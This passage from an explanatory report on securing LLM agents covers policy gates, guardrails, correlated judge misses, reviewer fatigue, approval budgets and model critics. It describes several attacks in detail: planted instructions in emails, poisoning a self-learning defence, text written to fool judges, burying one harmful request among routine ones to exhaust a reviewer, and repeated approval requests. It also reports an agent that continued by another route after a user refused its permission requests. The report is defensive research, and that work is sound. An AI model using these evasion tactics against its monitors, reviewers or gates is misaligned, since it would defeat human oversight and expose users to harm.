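An organization such as a hospital can have people review its policy before using it, but a policy that a model drafts for each task usually goes straight into use, so its safety depends on what the drafting model reads. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, in which the drafting model receives only the user's request and background information that the developer trusts, such as folder names, so text planted in an email can't reach it. But if the user asks the agent to carry out whatever tasks a manager's email contains, the model has to predict those tasks without reading the email. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem in Progent by updating the policy after each step, but the updates expose the drafting model to text that an attacker may have written.

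An attacker may also want rules that are too strict. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that learns new rules from the attacks it observes. They had an agent follow one planted instruction. SED recognised the attack, but it learned a rule that treated a whole type of request as unsafe, including requests from authorised users. The agent then completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests of that type (36%), compared with 50 of 50 when SED hadn't seen the attack. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. The agent did no worse on unrelated tasks, and SED continued to stop the original attack.

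Five different attempts to corrupt SED's learning or weaken its protection failed, so in these tests an attacker could make the defence stricter but not looser. The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted instruction. Three other models resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. SED is a guardrail rather than a gate because its learned rules guide a model. A gate with the same broad rule would deny every such request.

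SED can make the same mistake without an attacker, because it sometimes judges a harmless action to be an attack and learns from that. Noor and Jiang added a check that tests each new rule on invented legitimate requests and narrows the rule if it would deny them. The check raised completion from 52% to 88% in the second batch.

### Ordinary mistakes at an airline

A gate also catches mistakes that no attacker caused. *Reason Less, Verify More* examines these in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to change bookings. The agent has a document with the airline's rules, but the booking software accepts any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the rules forbid. In 78% of the failed runs, the bookings ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator who looked only for error messages would have missed these failures.

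The researchers wrote four gates that read the booking records before each change. They block cancellations that the airline's rules don't allow, baggage changes that violate the allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. The gates have no access to the benchmark's correct answers. They fail open, meaning that a request goes through if a gate crashes, which would help an attacker.

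With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate on 50 tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, over five runs of each task. In a repeat test with 15 new runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 21 percentage points in both tests. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising its chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task from 8% to 26%.

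If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly on the tasks where they denied something. They did so on 26 of the 50 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points

In one task that resembles an attack, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

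Blocking a mistake doesn't always lead the agent to complete the task. On one task, the agent repeatedly received the same denial and failed all five runs. Denials also include a reason, and some of the improvement may come from that explanation. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They didn't test whether repeating the relevant rules in the prompt would have helped as much.

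### How often was each gate right?

The researchers compared each denial with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a denial as correct if the reference solution also avoided the action, and as a false block if the solution included it. A gate's *precision* is the share of its denials that were correct. The audit also covered a fifth gate, for basic-economy bookings, which wasn't in the main test.

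| Gate | Denials | Correct | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

All five gates are fixed programs that read the same records, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42 and caused most of the 63 false blocks. Because the gates are deterministic, a mistake in a gate's rule produces the same error each time the same situation comes up.

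Precision is calculated only from the gate's denials, so it doesn't measure what share of legitimate baggage changes the gate denied. A company needs both figures, because a gate that makes only two denials a year, both wrong, has 0% precision but does little damage.

The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point improvement, but removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Even the passenger gate, which was never wrong, seemed to lower success. Differences of this size may be partly chance, so the precision figures are a better guide to which gate needs repair.

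### A stronger model and other tools

The researchers repeated the airline test with GPT-5.2, since superseded, to see whether a better model would follow the rules without a gate. Its success rate rose from 61.2% without the gates to 71.6% with them. The gates denied at least one request in 43 of 250 runs, so the stronger model still made requests that broke the rules.

The evidence for this gain is weaker. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers ran each task only five times and did not replicate the experiment. On three tasks, the gates fired and results got worse. The researchers had chosen the gates for the smaller model, and a set that suits one model may deny too much with another.

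The retail part of the benchmark gives a different result. Its tools already enforce the rules, so a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. In a test on eight tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 succeeded with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from a programming mistake that made a gate deny corrected requests the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, which tests multi-step tool use, the researchers' gate never triggered in 200 cases.

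### When a strict gate saves work

Let *p* be a gate's precision. Let *r* be the chance that a correct denial rescues a task that would otherwise have failed, and *l* the chance that a false block ruins a task that would otherwise have succeeded. The gate increases the number of completed tasks if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

For the cancellation gate, the right-hand side is zero, so any rescued task is a gain. For the baggage gate, *r* would have to be more than 20 times *l*. For the read-first gate, *r* has to be only about 0.29 times *l*, and *l* is probably low because an agent that hits a false block can read the record and try again. A false block therefore does little harm if the agent can then do what the rule requires, but a lot if it can't.

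A strict gate helps when the agent makes forbidden requests, the tools would otherwise carry them out, and the records show which requests are forbidden. It also blocks legitimate requests that look like forbidden ones. This happened on AgentDojo, where policies that treated outside data as untrusted cut the number of completed tasks by a third or more.

When some requests may come from attackers, the company also has to count the losses that denials prevent. Suppose a new rule at the shop denies 100 refunds a year, and only five of those requests are fraudulent. At $60 in lost business for each honest customer, the 95 false blocks cost $5,700. If each correct denial saves $180, the five save $900 in total and the shop should drop the rule. If each one stops a $5,000 fraud, they save $25,000, and even a rule with 5% precision is worth having. The shop can do better by sending all 100 refunds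 to a member of staff instead of denying them. Before switching the rule on, it can also test it on last year's honest refunds, as Mondl and colleagues did with their recordings, and count how many it would have denied.

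## Do further layers of defence add protection?

When the shop sends doubtful refunds to a member of staff, it adds a human check after the policy check. Security engineers call using several protections together *defence in depth*. Red Hat, a software company, gives the usual argument that this makes a single miss less likely to become a serious incident. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends it because nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model.

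An extra layer helps only if it stops some of what the others miss. Suppose the shop has two checks and each misses one harmful action in ten. If they miss for unrelated reasons, the second check misses a tenth of what got past the first, so one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through and the second check has added nothing but cost. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

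joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when ρ is zero. People who recommend layers usually assume this without measuring it.

Adding layers increases false blocks, because a legitimate request has to pass every layer. Two checks that each deny 5% of legitimate requests, for unrelated reasons, together deny 9.75%.

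### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different layers miss the same harmful action. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were harmful enough that a check should block them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four were judges, which are language models that read the proposed action and give a verdict. Three were Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was GPT-5.5.

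| Pair | Missed alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. Of those, the rules missed 7 and Haiku missed 29. Haiku therefore added much less protection to Opus than the rules did, even though it had a lower miss rate than the rules when each was tested alone. In the formula above, the result for Opus and Haiku corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

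Yang converts a joint miss rate into an effective number of layers. If each of *n* independent layers misses a share *g* of harmful actions, together they miss *g*^*n*. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

For *g*, Yang takes the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, *g* = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so

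*n* = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06

For the two judges, *g* is 0.105, and

*n* = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

Two equally accurate layers that missed exactly the same actions would score 1. The second judge therefore added about a third of the protection that an independent layer would have added. The score of 2.06 is above 2 only because 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus, slightly fewer than the 7.9 predicted by multiplying their miss rates.

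Adding more judges didn't help much. The three Claude models together were worth about 1.5 layers. Using judges from different companies also made little difference. When a DeepSeek judge was paired with each of the others, each pair was worth between 1.26 and 1.43 layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern using a different task and measure. Its panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on the same items far more often than expected by chance.

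It is unclear why judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for anyone to recognise as harmful, or similar training may lead the models to make the same mistakes. Yang tried to separate these explanations and found that difficulty explained from 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on the measure of difficulty used.

### How far the 1.3% can be trusted

Yang tested whether rules and judges fail independently and couldn't establish that they do. The test counted a pair as independent if a miss by the judge changed the odds of a miss by the rules by less than a factor of two in either direction. Three of the four rule-and-judge pairs had too few joint misses to tell, and the plausible range for the fourth extended past the limit. Yang discarded a looser test, which all four pairs passed, because two judges that clearly fail together also passed it. For the rules and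 Opus, the seven joint misses are compatible with about 1.7 to 2.5 effective layers, or a joint miss rate between 0.5% and 2.6%.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of action. One of the three collections of actions covered cloud accounts, passwords, databases and software build systems, which the rules weren't written for. The rules missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%). They missed about 6% in the other two collections, but their developers had tuned them on one of these and added rules to close gaps found with the other. A company whose agent works in a new area should expect something closer to the 52.9%. Even if the rules' misses are independent of the judge's, rules that miss half of the harmful actions will let through about half of those the judge misses.

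Yang added a set of rules for cloud systems, which caught 17 more harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection. The new rules reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by about a fifth, but the combined defence was no better than before because all four judges had already caught every one of those 17 actions. A layer's miss rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will add.

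Every layer missed most of the 558 risky commands in a collection from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of rule-and-judge pairs still overlapped less than those of pairs of judges, but they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

### When a judge passes the decision on

Each layer in Yang's test could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, more often than any other layer. It was by far the best judge if a review counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of harmful actions, but its miss rate was an ordinary 9.8% if a review counts as a miss.

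This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time to the advantage of the judge that deferred most. Besides its own accuracy, it affected these four:

- whether GPT-5.5's misses overlapped less with the other judges' misses
- whether pairing rules with a judge clearly beat pairing two judges in every comparison, or only in half of them
- how many extra harmful actions GPT-5.5 stopped as a fourth judge, which fell from 21 to 13
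- how much a company gained by mixing judges from different vendors

Adding rules still caught more misses than adding another judge. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted how many of the set's misses an added layer would catch. If reviews count as misses, the rules caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22. If reviews count as catches, the rules caught 31 and a fourth judge caught 21.

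Escalated actions should count as caught if they go to a careful reviewer with time to spare, and as missed if the reviewer approves everything. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it reports both counts.

### Layers under attack

Yang's study used a fixed collection of actions, and nobody was trying to get past the layers. The 1.3% is therefore the rate at which harmful actions like these get through, and a determined attacker could succeed more often. Seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and Opus, and an attacker who finds one such action can keep using it. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can also write an action that matches none of them and add text aimed at the judge, which reads the action too.

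In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested layers of defence against an attacker who knew them. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and ran an automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to write harmful text it should refuse. Because the study was about jailbreaks, none of its safeguards is a gate on actions.

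One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3% on its own, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%. A different kind of attack, using a thirtieth as many attempts, got past that same model 19% of the time.

The other six safeguards give a better test of layering. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately, 47.3% of the harmful requests succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six as a single system, 57.3% succeeded. The best of the six allowed 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, rather than the 17.4 expected from the separate tests.

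The combined safeguards also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests predicted. Without any defence, the model refused 8 of 100. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. Together, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, and this apparently caused refusals at later stages. A company therefore has to test the assembled system with both attacks and ordinary requests to find out how it behaves.

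### What another layer can add to a gate

Yang's rules are weaker than the gates that protect refunds in the shop. The rules only match text and don't look anything up, so they can't detect that a $150 refund exceeds the $60 the customer paid. Their miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a gate that reads the payment record would fail.

For such a gate, a single miss rate is also the wrong summary. If the gate can't be bypassed and its records are correct, it stops every harmful action the policy forbids and none that the policy permits. Let *m* be the share of harmful proposals that the policy permits, and let *q* be the share of those permitted ones that another layer misses. Then

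joint miss rate = *m* × *q*

No assumption of independence is necessary, but *q* must be measured on in-policy attacks. A detector's 95% catch rate on injected shell commands is irrelevant if the gate already forbids those commands, and the same detector may catch hardly any false sentences in a permitted report.

### Guardrails in front of the gate

Aljumaily and colleagues combined the strictest gate in their 13-task study with two guardrails. One marks untrusted text as data, and the other scans for attacks. They tested the combination on the same two real models, with 156 attack episodes for each model.

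| Defence | 1.5B: attacks executed | 1.5B: tasks completed | 7B: attacks executed | 7B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 1.3% | 71% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Gate with guardrails | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

No attack succeeded in 156 episodes against the gate and guardrails combined. The gate had already stopped every attack except the false pressure report, and the guardrails kept both models from writing that report. Even for fixed attacks like these, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

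Adding the guardrails to the gate reduced the smaller model's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 71% to 44%. The detector had also lowered this rate without a gate. The larger model's completion rate did not fall. For the smaller model, two fewer successful attacks in 156 do not make up for losing more than a third of the useful work.

In the simulation, adding the guardrails brought a similar gain against ordinary attackers. A single disguised attempt succeeded 3.9% of the time with the gate alone and 0.3% with the guardrails added. Against a compromised model, which ignores any warning, adding them left the success rate at 23.1%. The guardrails made harmful proposals rarer, but the worst case still depended on the policy.

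A detector that runs on a separate model might still work when the proposer is compromised, a possibility the simulation doesn't cover. But the attacker writes the text that the detector reads, so the company would have to assume that some wording gets past it.

### A person behind the gate

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a human reviewer, who can judge whether a report is true when the gate can't. They ran this part without real people or real models. The reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

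*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L*, which represents fatigue, is the average number of legitimate approval requests per task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests from the same attacker. When *L* is 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful requests at the start and 36% after ten earlier attempts and requests.

The first version required a reviewer's approval for any action that scores 8 or more on the study's 10-point harm scale, such as changing an industrial controller. This stopped no additional attacks, because the gate had already denied every harmful action that serious, and the reviewer saw only legitimate requests.

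The version that helped used taint tracking. Once the agent had read untrusted data, any action scoring 3 or more, including writing a report, needed approval. Against a compromised model, mean harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 and the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. The reviewer had to answer 0.57 requests per ordinary task, and the agent completed about 1% fewer tasks. With a threshold above 3 for tainted sessions, the reports no longer reached the reviewer and the whole benefit disappeared.

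Limiting approval for untainted work to the most serious actions was slightly safer. Approval requests fell from 0.56 to 0.38 per task, and mean harm fell from 0.21 to 0.19 because the simulated reviewer was less tired.

When taint tracking fails in the simulation, harm under the strict gate returns to 0.69 but goes no higher, because the gate doesn't depend on the tracking. With a weaker gate that checks only arguments, some severe actions reach the reviewer. If the system relies on taint to decide which of those to send for approval, a tracking failure raises the share of episodes with a severe action from 1.7% to 7.7%. A change that saves reviewers' time can therefore unintentionally make one layer depend on another.

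### Review without a gate

When the simulated reviewer worked without a gate, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode, and mean harm was 10 out of 10. Making the reviewer tireless and immune to repetition reduced the share of episodes with a severe action only to 92.6%.

Repetition explains this result. Suppose a reviewer at the shop catches nine out of ten bad requests, no matter how many arrive. After *k* bad requests, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for the first request and 90% by the twenty-second. A compromised model can ask again after each refusal without penalty. In a similar case, a practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

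An *approval budget* is a fixed limit on the number of requests that a task may send for approval. Once the task has used them up, software denies any further request automatically. Aljumaily and colleagues tried several limits against the compromised model:

| Requests allowed per task | Severe episodes, review without a gate | Mean harm, review without a gate | Mean harm, gate and review |
|---|---|---|---|
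| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 0.24 |

A budget of one lowered the gated system's task completion rate by about half a percentage point. Without a gate, the same budget lowered it by 4 points, and the attacker still got a severe action through in about one episode in six. The budget limits the attacker's chances to fool the reviewer, but it can't improve any single decision.

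The shop would have to choose carefully what the budget covers. If each email starts a new task with a new budget, a customer who sends 50 emails gets 50 chances. A limit per customer or per day prevents this. With a daily limit, however, an attacker could use up the day's approvals on purpose, and honest customers would have to wait until the next day, as with the daily cap on refunds.

### How carefully do people review?

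The simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of harmful requests, and real reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of the permission prompts in its coding tool. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

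Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands. Hyrax reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and that the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers caught the same 13.6% of the false reports in the 13-task study, mean harm would fall from 0.69 to about 0.60, even if each report came up for approval only once.

Anthropic's own classifier, a model that replaces most of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic sells the tool and designed the comparison. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which an earlier version of the classifier let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions changed files by a route that the classifier didn't check. The two tests used different versions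 and different commands, so neither gives the miss rate that a company should expect.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 hand-labelled coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the system sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Both figures are high because the model that scored the actions was bad at telling which were dangerous.

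An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful request among harmless ones. Suppose the system escalates 88% of routine actions and the attacker first generates 50. The reviewer sees 44 of them, so the harmful request is the 45th, 20 past the limit, and the reviewer misses it with probability 20 × 0.02 = 40%. If the system escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer starts to tire. These results follow from the assumed curve, and Turan didn't test any people, but the decline in Anthropic's test suggests that the curve's direction is right.

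Approval prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions went through with automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work.

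Some companies have concluded that people should see fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to human reviewers. Asking users to review plans may also help. According to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they seem to read a plan more carefully than a command. However, approving a plan doesn't limit what a compromised model does afterwards unless a gate blocks actions outside the plan.

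A gate helps with fatigue because it settles most requests without asking anyone. In the shop, staff never see a refund request that exceeds the price or goes to the wrong card. They see only large refunds and the few that the rules can't settle, so they can take a minute over each.

### Model-based critics

Staff can't read every email the shop's agent sends, and the rules can't detect whether an email is misleading. A *critic*, a separate model that checks another model's proposed actions, can at least assess what the email means. The case for a critic is strongest when an attack depends on the meaning of text. Such attacks made up more than four fifths of those that got through when Tiffany and colleagues tested their policy engine against a fully compromised agent.

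Google uses a critic alongside fixed rules in Chrome's browsing agent. According to Google Cloud, the critic reads only metadata describing a proposed action, not the web content behind it, and compares the action with the user's goal. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach the critic directly. Such a critic could flag a payment by an agent that was asked only to compare hotels, even if the rules allow payments. It would probably pass the false pressure report, because the tool and the file are the ones the user asked for.

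To catch the false report, a critic has to read it, and then the attacker can write to the critic. The company can limit what the attacker gains by letting the critic deny actions but never approve one that the gate has denied. If *C*(*s*) is the set of actions that the critic accepts, the executor carries out only actions in

*P*(*s*) ∩ *C*(*s*)

which can't be larger than the permitted set *P*(*s*). An attacker who fools the critic completely is back to choosing among the actions that the policy permits. An attacker can also try to make the critic reject honest work, so the shop would want a person to look at what it rejects.

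Suppose the shop's agent sends 10,000 emails a year, and attackers have made 50 of them misleading. A critic that catches 60% of these stops 30. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, staff have about 130 emails to read, or two or three a week. Nearly a quarter of those are misleading, which gives reviewers good reason to keep reading carefully. The other 20 misleading emails still go out, and an attacker who learns what the critic flags could raise that number.

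A second critic that read the same emails would probably add less protection than you would expect from its own test results, because Yang's judges often missed the same actions. The shop would do better to give its one critic the order records, so that the critic can compare a promised delivery date with the courier's. If the email has a separate field for the date, ordinary software can make that comparison, and the shop can move the check into the gate.
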